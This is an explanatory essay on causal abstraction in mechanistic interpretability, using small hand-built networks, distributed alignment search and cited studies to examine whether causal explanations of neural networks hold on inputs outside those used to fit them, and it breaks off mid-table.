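# Whether causal explanations of neural networks hold on new inputs

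## What does it mean for an algorithm to explain a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it and passes the result through a fixed function. The numbers computed between the input and the output are the network's activations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. A finished network may have billions of weights.

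In one sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, because anyone who has the weights can trace every multiplication. But a list of multiplications doesn't explain the principles behind the network's behavior. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain them by using the network's internals to recover an algorithm that a person can follow.

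In causal abstraction, one of the field's main tools, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm with named variables (the high-level algorithm) and pairs its variables with parts of the network's activations. The researcher then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. This check always uses a particular collection of inputs, and the definitions leave open whether the explanation still describes the network on other inputs.

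### Same answers, different algorithms

A network that receives three numbers x, y and z and always outputs their sum might add x and y first and then add z, or it might add y and z first and then add x. The outputs are identical either way, so checking them can't show which order the network uses.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test such a hypothesis by intervening on the network's activations. For example, the hypothesis might be that the activations at some location hold x + y. The test runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the activations at that location. It then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrites the activations at that location with the recorded ones before the remaining layers run. If the location holds x + y and the later layers use it as that sum, the output has to be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If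 it holds only x, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the later layers don't use the location, the output stays at 6.

This operation, an interchange intervention, runs the network on one input while setting part of its activations to the values they have on another. Many researchers call it activation patching. It differs from the older technique of probing, in which a researcher trains a small model to predict some quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no causal role.

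One correct 12 proves little. An introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab treats a single match as evidence that the location plays the role of the variable, but makes the full claim only if the network and algorithm agree "on all inputs". Most of the trouble with whether explanations hold on new inputs comes from how researchers define "all inputs".

### The condition for abstraction

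To compare a network with an algorithm, one needs to describe both in the same terms, as causal models. A causal model consists of a set of variables, the possible values of each, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. If the dependencies contain no loops, one can run the model forward from the inputs to compute every variable's value. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms with constants and leaves the rest unchanged.

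The running example comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to say whether the pairs show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". Two matching pairs count as showing the same relation, and so do two mismatched pairs. Psychologists have long used this task, hierarchical equality, to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The obvious algorithm has four inputs A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

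- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 (true) if B1 = B2, and 0 (false) otherwise.

On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. If we intervene to hold B1 at 0, the answer C changes to 1. A1 and A2 are still equal, but B1 no longer depends on them.

A neural network is also a causal model. Each neuron is a variable, and its mechanism is a weighted sum followed by a fixed function. An abstraction map, written τ, relates the network to the algorithm by taking a state of the network and returning values for the algorithm's variables. In the simplest case, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of neurons, a small function converts that group's activations into a value of the variable, and the map ignores any neurons left over. The map also translates interventions,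 so forcing a group of neurons to certain activations counts as forcing the variable to the value those activations represent.

Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, i for an intervention on the network and ω(i) for its translation. Then H is a causal abstraction of L when

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a translation. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state. On the right, one translates the intervention first and runs the algorithm. Both routes have to end at the same values, for the intermediate variables as well as for the answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this relation (once one may also re-describe the network's activations in new coordinates, of which more below) is a good analysis of what it is for a physical system to implement a computation. They don't think that every implementation in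 this sense is a good explanation, and their reason has to do with unseen inputs.

### A network that compares two pairs

For hierarchical equality they build a network by hand, small enough to check on paper. It uses the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Its four inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and its first hidden layer has four neurons:

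ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of the first two can be positive, and their sum is the absolute difference within the first pair, p = |x₁ − x₂|. In the same way the last two sum to q = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output neuron adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and applies ReLU once more:

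y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of zero means "same relation", and any positive output means "different relations". The coefficient is 0.99 rather than 1 because |p − q| − (p + q) is never positive, so with a coefficient of 1 the network would answer "same relation" to every input. With 0.99, an input on which exactly one pair differs leaves a remainder of 0.01, so the network answers "different relations".

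The abstraction map pairs each A with the corresponding input. It pairs B1 with the first two hidden neurons and sets B1 to 1 when their activations are equal. It pairs B2 with the other two in the same way. It pairs C with y and sets C to 1 when y is zero. The map skips the second hidden layer because nothing in the algorithm corresponds to it.

With (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base input and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, we patch the two hidden neurons that belong to the first pair.

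| Run | First pair's neurons | Second pair's neurons | p, q | Output y | B1, B2 | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | false |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | false |
| Base, first pair patched from source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | true |

After the patch, the network computes |1 − 1| − 0.99 × 2 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, meaning "same relation". The algorithm, with B1 set to its source value of 0, compares 0 with 0 and also answers true. Both answers have changed from false to true. The answer on the source was also false, so the patch can't have simply copied the source's answer. The network has combined a relation from one input with a relation from the other, as the algorithm does.

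Here we can check every possible swap. The 16 inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for swapping B1, another 256 for swapping B2, and 4,096 for swapping both from two different sources. But the output depends on the hidden neurons only through p and q, and each of these is still 0 or 1 after any such swap, so we only need to check four cases. The network and the algorithm agree in all four, so the explanation is exact on inputs of 0 and 1.

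Checking every case quickly becomes impractical. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count 81 inputs for a version of the task with three possible shapes instead of two digits. They count 6,561 combinations for interventions on a single intermediate variable and 531,441 for interventions on both. A language model's inputs are sentences, so researchers can only test a sample.

### When variables do not line up with neurons

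The hand-built network keeps its two comparisons in separate neurons because its designers put them there. Training does not favor this separation, and trained networks tend to spread a single quantity over many neurons, each of which helps represent several quantities at once.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network of two hidden neurons that computes logical AND. The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

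h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°, h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means true. The network gets all four inputs right. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in variable V1 and the second in variable V2, then takes their conjunction. The natural guess is therefore that h₁ corresponds to V1.

With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm outputs true when V1 is overwritten with true. In the network, the corresponding swap raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which means false. The network fails the test even though its ordinary outputs are all correct. This doesn't show that it fails to implement the algorithm, because the swap used the wrong coordinates. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that are exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first of these and rotating forward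 again gives an output of 0.08, which means true.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this change of coordinates the alignment map, φ. It is an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations so that each variable of the algorithm gets its own block of coordinates. Because φ is invertible, one can always recover the original activations. The abstraction map τ first applies φ, then converts each block into a value of its variable. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, each variable sits in its own group of neurons, as in the hand-built network. If φ is a rotation, each variable occupies a set of directions in the space of activations. φ can also be a more flexible, non-linear function, but this creates problems of its own.

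### Distributed alignment search

One can see the right rotation in the AND network by looking at the weights, but nobody can do this in a layer with hundreds of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, learns the rotation by gradient descent, the same gradual reduction of error used to train networks. The researcher first chooses the algorithm, the layer to search, and the number of coordinates for each variable. The search then repeats the following steps.

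1. Draw a base input b and a source input s, and pick a variable of the algorithm to swap.
2. Run the algorithm on b with that variable set to the value it has on s. The resulting output is the target.
3. Run the network on both inputs as far as the chosen layer, and multiply each vector of activations by the rotation matrix R.
4. Copy the coordinates that belong to the variable from the rotated source vector into the rotated base vector, and undo the rotation.
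5. Let the remaining layers finish, compare the network's output with the target, and adjust R to bring them closer.

Steps 3 and 4 fit into one line. If h(b) and h(s) are the activations on the two inputs, P₁ keeps only the variable's coordinates and P₀ keeps only the others, the network continues from

h* = R⁻¹(P₀ R h(b) + P₁ R h(s))

The loss in step 5 is the cross-entropy, the sum over all examples of −log of the probability that the network gives to the target when it runs on from h*. With several variables, the same formula uses a separate source for each. Only R changes during training. The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen, because the aim is to find structure in the network rather than train it in. Recent work still follows this method. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same cycle of rotating, swapping and rotating back, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026)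 applies DAS to Llama, a language model from Meta, with a matrix that picks out a few directions instead of rotating the whole space.

The score that comes out of all this is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. For N interventions, with base inputs bₙ and source inputs sₙ,

IIA = (1/N) × Σₙ [network's output on bₙ after the swap from sₙ = algorithm's output on bₙ after the same swap]

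where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement on answers. With distinct sources it is the stricter test, as the AND network showed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as the objects, and ran DAS on it. In the first layer of 16 neurons, the best rotation reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both comparisons. A brute-force search over groups of unrotated neurons reached only 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. In the third layer, even DAS reached only 0.50.

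A high IIA is a weaker condition than the equation for causal abstraction in two ways. First, IIA measures agreement only on the final output, whereas the equation covers every variable. DAS never specifies the part of τ that would determine which activations mean B1 = 1; as Sutter and colleagues observe, the method treats a low loss as sufficient evidence that such a map exists. Second, IIA is an average. With an IIA of 0.97, the algorithm fails to predict the network's output for three swaps in a hundred, and the score doesn't show whether those failures are scattered at random or all involve one kind of input. Stricter measures exist, such as the largest discrepancy over all interventions, but IIA is the one that people report.

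An algorithm can still be a good explanation without a perfect score. In their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the equality algorithm except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as a match. An algorithm with that exception built in would score higher. But the original may well explain more, since it lets us say that the network gives the wrong answer because it misrepresents this pair as equal.

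Even a perfect score doesn't settle what the activations contain. A second DAS experiment used BERT, an early language model from Google, trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a perfect match with an algorithm that has a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation, within the coordinates of that variable, split them almost perfectly (IIA of up to 0.98) into one part for each word. The apparent entailment relation was a pair of stored words. A similar attempt on the equality network did no better than chance, so there the relation was represented separately from the objects. This difference matters for predicting behavior on new inputs, because a variable for entailment in general suggests that the network can handle word pairs it has not encountered, which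 two stored words do not.

### Two sets of data

One set of examples trains the network, and a second set is used to fit the explanation. The inputs in the second set are the fitting data. In the equality experiment, the researchers generated 1.92 million examples to train the network. They then froze its weights and generated 640,000 more examples to learn the rotation for each candidate algorithm, and 19,200 to test it.

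A training example for the network contains four objects and the correct answer, while a fitting example contains a base input, one or more source inputs, and the answer the algorithm gives after the swap. That answer is often wrong for the original base input. Terms like "training accuracy" are therefore ambiguous. The IIA scores that Geiger, Wu and colleagues tabulate were measured on the data used to train the rotation rather than the network.

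The term "new inputs" can be misleading in the same way. Suppose someone fits a rotation on sentences about Anna and Tom and then applies the explanation to sentences about Maria. The name Maria appeared many times in the language model's training data, but it is new in the sense that it wasn't used to fit the rotation. An explanation transfers if the same algorithm and the same map, without refitting, remain faithful on such inputs, meaning that they still correctly describe the network's computation. Fitting a new rotation to the sentences about Maria and getting a high IIA would show only that some map works on each set, which is a weaker result.

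Researchers commonly hold back some of the interchange examples for testing, as Sutter and colleagues do. These examples are not used to fit the map, but they have the same source, templates and range of values as those that are. A distribution shift, such as a change in names, wording or currency, is a harder test of an explanation.

### Only activations that some input produces

The equation for causal abstraction applies to every intervention that has a translation, but the definition so far leaves open which interventions those are. One could in principle set the hidden neurons to any values. Sutter and colleagues note that practitioners typically use only activations that actual inputs produce, and call such interventions input-restricted. Interchange interventions are input-restricted by construction.

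The hand-built network shows why the restriction is sensible. If we force the first pair's two neurons to (1, 1) on the input (0, 0, 0, 0), their activations are equal, so the formula for B1 gives "same" and the algorithm returns true. But the network adds the two neurons, gets p = 2, and outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means false. This mismatch shouldn't count against the explanation, because the neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and no input can make both positive.

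In their formal treatment, Geiger and colleagues build the restriction into the abstraction map. The map assigns a pattern of activations the value that the algorithm's variable takes on an input that produces the pattern. The proposed abstraction fails if two inputs produce the same pattern but different values of the variable. The map assigns no value to patterns that no input produces.

All of this is relative to a set of inputs. The set supplies the sample for the average, and it also determines which activations a researcher may swap in and which of them the map can translate. Excluding activations that no possible input produces loses nothing, but this rule also excludes activations that only inputs outside the set would produce. With inputs of 0 and 1, for example, the hidden neurons of the equality network never take the value 2. The formula for B1 can translate a 2, but tests on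 those inputs can't show whether the network treats a 2 as the translation implies, and on large enough numbers the network no longer matches the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise the same worry about DAS in trained networks. They note that the search may find a variable that the network realizes only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and that a more powerful search can overfit in this way more easily.

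## How can an explanation be exact on tested inputs and wrong on new ones?

A researcher fits an explanation on a set of inputs D and finds no exceptions there. The researcher then wants to rely on it for a larger set D′, which contains D and some new inputs. The network L, the algorithm H and the abstraction map τ stay the same.

Let I(D) be the interchange interventions that use only inputs from D, together with the ordinary runs on those inputs. The explanation is exact on D if

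τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every i in I(D).

The explanation transfers to D′ if the same equation, with τ and ω unchanged, holds for every i in I(D′). Exactness on the tested inputs doesn't imply this, because it doesn't constrain interventions that involve a new input.

There are usually many untested swaps. If the equality network's inputs can be 2 as well as 0 or 1, the number of ways to swap B1 rises from 256 to 6,561. Of these, 2,080 combine an old input with a new one and 4,225 use two new ones, so the original tests cover about 4% of the total.

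The equation can also hold trivially, because it applies only to interventions that have a translation. In the definition that Sutter and colleagues use, ω is defined for an intervention on the network only if the states it allows translate into exactly the states that some intervention on the algorithm allows. If τ had no value for anything a new input produces, the equation would hold on D′ because there would be nothing new to check. Transfer therefore also requires coverage, meaning that every intervention in I(D′) has a translation. In their formal treatment, Geiger and colleagues map any state that τ can't translate to a special symbol, ⊥. The algorithm never takes that value, so an untranslatable state counts as a mismatch.

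An explanation that is exact on D can then fail on D′ in four ways:

- The network stops computing what the algorithm computes.
- The algorithm has no place for the new input.
- The map has no value for the new activations.
- The network still computes what the algorithm computes, but the map reads the wrong part of the activations.

### The equality network on larger numbers

The equality network computes p and q, the differences within the two pairs, and outputs y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). An output of zero means "same relation". To test the network on larger numbers, we must first let the algorithm's inputs A1 to A4 be any whole numbers. B1 still records whether A1 = A2, and B2 whether A3 = A4.

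On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches, so the algorithm sets B1 and B2 to 0 and answers "same relation". The map also gives 0 for both, because the hidden neurons hold (200, 0) for the first pair and (1, 0) for the second, and the two activations in each pair are unequal. But the network outputs |200 − 1| − 0.99 × 201 = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means "different relations".

If p is the larger difference and q the smaller, the expression inside the last ReLU equals 0.01p − 1.99q, which is positive only when p is more than 199 times q. So on any input, the network tests whether one difference is more than 199 times the other. On inputs of 0 and 1, this is true exactly when one pair matches and the other doesn't.

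The explanation is also exact on all 1.6 billion inputs made of four whole numbers from 0 to 199, and on every swap between them. It fails once we allow 200. It can also fail within the tested range, as on (1, 0, 0.005, 0), where every number is between 0 and 1 but the output is 0.00005 and the answer is wrong.

A better map can't fix this. The output y is 0.01 on both (200, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), but the algorithm returns "same" for the first and "different" for the second, so no function of y can give the right answer for both.

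An explanation can fail on a new input even when the network answers that input correctly. Suppose we add only (200, 0, 0, 0) to the original 16 inputs. The network correctly outputs 2, meaning "different relations", for this input and "same relation" for (1, 0, 1, 0). If we patch the values of the first pair's neurons from (200, 0, 0, 0) into the run on (1, 0, 1, 0), then p = 200 and q = 1, so the network answers "different". The algorithm, with B1 and B2 both 0, answers "same". The explanation therefore fails on the enlarged set, but someone who checked only the network's answers without patching would miss this, because all 17 are correct.

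### Inputs with no translation

Before we could test 200, we had to extend the algorithm, which was originally defined only for inputs of 0 and 1. This was easy because equality has an obvious meaning for all numbers. It would be harder to extend an algorithm that adds two-digit numbers using variables for the ones digits, the tens digits and the carry, because it has no variable for a hundreds digit and there is more than one way to introduce one.

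Explanations of language models usually cover only a small part of what the model does. *Research agenda*, a proposal for formalizing abstractions of computations, gives the example of a subcircuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The subcircuit handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". An explanation of this subcircuit discards all information about the rest of the network, so it doesn't cover the network's behavior on most inputs. This is reasonable for explaining a single behavior, and becomes a mistake only if someone applies the explanation to another kind of sentence.

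It can be unclear whether an algorithm covers an input. In their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can say whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If we think the child follows the equality algorithm, we can replace the faces with arrows that point up or down. The algorithm covers arrows if we let A3 and A4 stand for directions, and it then predicts that a child who can tell up from down will succeed. If the child fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the original test didn't probe the general ability, and that B2 stood at best for sameness within some limited domain. But someone who had proposed the algorithm only for shapes and faces wouldn't have to withdraw anything.

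The map can also have gaps. On inputs of 0 and 1, the first pair's neurons have only three activation patterns, and the map for B1 can naturally be written as a table or a formula. The table assigns 1 to (0, 0) and 0 to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The formula gives 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 otherwise. The two agree on all the original inputs. On an input that begins (2, 0), the activations are also (2, 0). The formula correctly gives 0, but the table has no entry for that pattern.

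Geiger and colleagues use a construction like the table in their formal treatment. In their version of the task with three shapes, each shape enters the network as an arbitrary pair of numbers, such as (0.682, 0.333), and the map is undefined for every other pair, so a fourth shape would have no translation even at the input. A formula can make predictions about new cases, which a table can't, but its values outside D are a guess.

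Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes it hard to notice when a source input has no proper translation into the explanation's terms. DAS can rotate any vector of activations, however unusual, so swapping in activations from an unfamiliar source input still produces an output, which is counted as right or wrong in the accuracy score. The score doesn't distinguish source inputs with no proper translation from those the explanation gets wrong.

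### A map that reads the wrong variable

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example of a correct algorithm with an incorrect map. The network has two inputs, X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3. X2 and the remaining variable, X4, have no effect on the output. The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2.

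The post uses only two inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal. The map correctly takes Y2 from X3 and Y3 from X5, but it takes Y1 from X2, which has no effect. The table compares the values of (Y1, Y2, Y3) translated from the network's state with those the algorithm computes. Forcing X3 to a value it already has changes nothing, so the first four rows contain every test that matters on the original inputs.

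| Input (X1, X2) | X3 forced to | Network, translated | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | not forced | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | not forced | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0), new | not forced | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1), new | not forced | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The explanation passes every test on the original inputs but fails on both new inputs. If we change the map so that Y1 comes from X1, every row matches. The network is a chain of copies, as the algorithm implies, but the chain begins at X1.

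Telling X1 from X2 requires changing one without the other, which produces (1, 0) or (0, 1), and neither is in the original set. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for language models. If the sentiment and the topic of a text always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes can't recover either one separately. The paper compares this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. This situation is easy to create by accident. For example, if every template sentence in a collection begins with its subject, a map that follows the subject and a map that follows the first word would get identical scores.

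### Parasite features in language models

A map can also go wrong in this way when no two properties of the inputs coincide. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment in which a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects is given one extra neuron. The neuron records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a map can still make gender seem to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

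Here is an example with made-up numbers. Let g be the activation of the gender neuron, and let n be the activation along the direction that controls the verb, where negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". All the subjects are singular, with n = −0.5. Suppose the map uses the sum g + n as the supposed gender variable and the difference g − n as the other coordinate. "The man next to the counter" has g = −1, so its sum is −1.5 and its difference is −0.5. "The woman next to the counter" has g = 1, so its sum is 0.5. If we patch the woman's sum into the man's run and convert back, we get g = 0 and n = 0.5, and the model now continues with "are". The intervention has changed n because the two subjects differ in gender, although nothing in the model connects gender to n.

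Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that tells the inputs apart with a direction that steers the output, even though the network itself doesn't use the first to set the second. This example would mislead few people, because the model still writes "the woman is" when nobody intervenes. A parasite feature is more likely to mislead people when the algorithm is plausible and agrees with the network's ordinary answers.

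The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, taking the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, and patching it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers did not find such a variable using maps limited to rotations. They did find one using a slightly more flexible map, which follows the rotation with a linear transformation of two coordinates. Interventions using this map also worked on sums that the researchers had not used to fit it.

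The researchers then looked at the plane spanned by those two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but moving along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by ten. By contrast, in subject-verb agreement, a genuine case, the inputs already lay in the regions that produce their own outputs. When the researchers removed the suspect plane from the activations, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If digits are evenly distributed, about 45% of sums need a carry, so a network that got its carry from this plane should have done much worse.

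Removing random planes reduced accuracy slightly less, to 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13. Sutter and colleagues also point out that language models can compensate for damage, so the ablation isn't conclusive. But in a further experiment, they linked the same carry-detecting direction to shifts by amounts other than ten. Carrying a one can't produce such shifts, so the success of the original interventions is poor evidence that the model carries in this way.

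### Is failed transfer a separate defect?

Under the LessWrong post, one commenter argued that any explanation of this sort depends on its set of inputs. For any network, any algorithm that abstracts it, and any finite set of inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently elsewhere. To do this, the commenter numbers the inputs from 1 to n and gives the new network this number as an extra input. The number has no effect up to n, but the network adds 1 to its results for any higher number.

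Adding one neuron to the equality network can make its explanation exact on the tested inputs and wrong on new ones. The neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 1), and ten times its value is added to the sum inside the final ReLU. The neuron is always zero on inputs of 0 and 1, and the map ignores it, so the explanation remains exact on all 16 inputs and all the swaps between them. On (2, 2, 1, 1), both pairs match, but the network outputs 10 and answers "different relations". No interchange intervention on the original inputs can distinguish the two networks. Inspecting the weights could reveal the extra neuron, as could forcing it to a positive value. But interventions are usually restricted to activations that some input in the set produces, which rules out the second method.

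The post's author agreed and called the result unsurprising. The author thinks that causal abstraction offers no guarantee about other inputs, and that people in the field should think harder about which assumptions would provide that guarantee. But the author had meant to make a different point in the post, that an abstraction can misrepresent the mechanism even on the inputs where it holds.

Another commenter proposed that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and break on contrived ones, and an explanation of the typical case is still useful. The explanation in the puzzle would then apply only when x₁ = x₂. (*Bucketing the Good Apples* presents a method for finding such conditions.) The author replied that this condition makes the explanation's predictions correct, but doesn't make it a good account of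 the mechanism on those inputs.

The reply seems right, and the equality network helps to show why. If we add the condition "all inputs are 0 or 1" to that network's explanation, the result is true, because on those inputs the hidden neurons do record whether each pair matches, and the later layers do compare the two results. The explanation had only been applied too widely. If we add "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation in the puzzle, it still implies that the output is 1 because X2 is 1, which is false even on the input (1, 1). This explanation was therefore wrong from the start, and testing new inputs revealed the error.

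Whether the explanation in the puzzle is faithful on its original inputs depends on the definition of faithfulness. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a task. Across the task's inputs, the algorithm's output has to stay within a given error of the output of the circuit it abstracts. By this standard the explanation is perfectly faithful on (0, 0) and (1, 1), even though it fails on (1, 0). *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) follows an older definition, under which an explanation is faithful to the degree that it represents the model's true reasoning process. By that standard the explanation was unfaithful even on (0, 0) and (1, 1). This definition is hard to apply to complex models because, as the paper acknowledges, their true reasoning process is typically unknown.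 Testing new inputs is then one of the few ways to discover that an explanation misdescribes the process.

Geiger, Harding and Icard dispute the standard that the puzzle sets for explanations. If the aim is to explain one precisely delimited behavior of one system at one time, they find it hard to see what anyone could demand beyond a causal abstraction. But they think this is almost never the aim, because we see only a small sample of what a system does, we want to predict the rest, and the tasks we care about have no sharp boundary. So if (1, 0) might ever come up, both sides would reject the map that reads X2. They disagree about whether anything is wrong with that map if (1, 0) never comes up.

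Here the puzzle's author has the stronger case, because the network's wiring determines the answer, whatever the set of inputs. Geiger and colleagues define one variable as directly dependent on another if changing only the second changes the first in at least one setting. That setting can be one that no input in D produces. By this definition, X3 depends on X1 and not on X2, which anyone with access to the network can check. The check is much less useful in a large network, where a typical neuron depends to some degree on most of the neurons in the layer before it, and the puzzle's author doesn't expect an easy fix.

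The reverse inference, from success on new inputs to faithfulness, is weaker. The supposed carry variable in Llama worked on sums outside the fitting data. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a cleaner example, a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. One records whether the first pair matches. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this from the two intermediate variables, which are equal exactly when the second pair matches. With this change of coordinates, the usual algorithm is an exact abstraction of the circuit on all 16 inputs, so no further input of 0s and 1s could count against it. Geiger, Harding and Icard still expect many people to deny that a system built this way really uses the algorithm. The exact match gives us no reason to expect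 that the system could compare a second pair of new objects, such as arrows.

Joshi and colleagues treat failure under a distribution shift as a failure of identification, meaning that the data were compatible with several explanations and the researcher had no grounds for choosing the one that failed. This fits the puzzle well, because the map that reads X1 and the map that reads X2 both have perfect scores. It also fits the equality network, if we count "one difference is more than 199 times the other" as a rival algorithm. The remedy in both cases is to add inputs for which the candidate explanations predict different results, or to claim less. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. They attribute this mainly to unsettled terminology. One recurring pattern was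 generalizing a finding beyond the single distribution it came from.

When an explanation fails on new inputs, refitting the map can help show why. In the puzzle, a new map makes the same algorithm exact on all four inputs, so the old map was at fault. No such map exists for the equality network, so either the algorithm has to change or the explanation needs a narrower scope. But a successful refit is evidence against the old map only if the new map comes from a restricted class, such as rotations. If the class is flexible enough to match the algorithm to almost any network, we learn very little about this network by finding a map that works.

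## Can a flexible enough map fit any algorithm to any network, and does such a fit transfer?

The definition of causal abstraction requires only that an alignment map be invertible. Researchers who use only rotations are making an additional assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues drop that assumption in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and prove that, under five conditions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers every interchange intervention a researcher could run.

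Under this unrestricted definition, a network that solves hierarchical equality implements the algorithm that compares both pairs. It also implements one that stores only the first comparison, and one that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. We would therefore learn nothing specific to this network from an exact fit.

### What the theorem assumes

1. One can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends.
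2. Two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead the network to give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets a neuron of its own, in an order that matches the order of the computation, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

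Text satisfies the first condition, because one can list all one-character strings, then all two-character strings, and so on. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, satisfies the second with probability 1 when its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision. This isn't obvious, since functions such as ReLU discard information. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third condition can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow to make every word in the vocabulary the top choice, though this seems to be rare in practice.

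The hand-built equality network violates the second condition, and the theorem's conclusion fails for it. Its first hidden layer holds the same four zeros for the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Suppose the algorithm stores a copy of the first entry of the input, and we patch that variable from (1, 0, 0, 0) into both. Then (0, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), for which the answer is "different relations", while (1, 1, 0, 0) is unchanged and its answer is still "same relation". But the activations are identical, so any map at that layer produces the same output for both and gets one of them wrong. Trained networks seem to erase information this thoroughly only rarely. They usually leave a small numerical trace of the input, which is enough for the proof to work.

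### How to build a map that always fits

A small example shows how the proof works. A network copies two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, into hidden neurons h₁ and h₂. It outputs h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, where a positive output means true, so it computes logical AND. The proposed algorithm also computes AND, but it uses a variable V that records whether the inputs differ, a comparison that nothing in the network makes. The algorithm returns true if x₁ is 1 and V is "no".

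We now define a map φ that numbers the four hidden states and writes the number into both coordinates.

| Input and hidden state | Coordinates under φ | V (do the inputs differ?) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | no |
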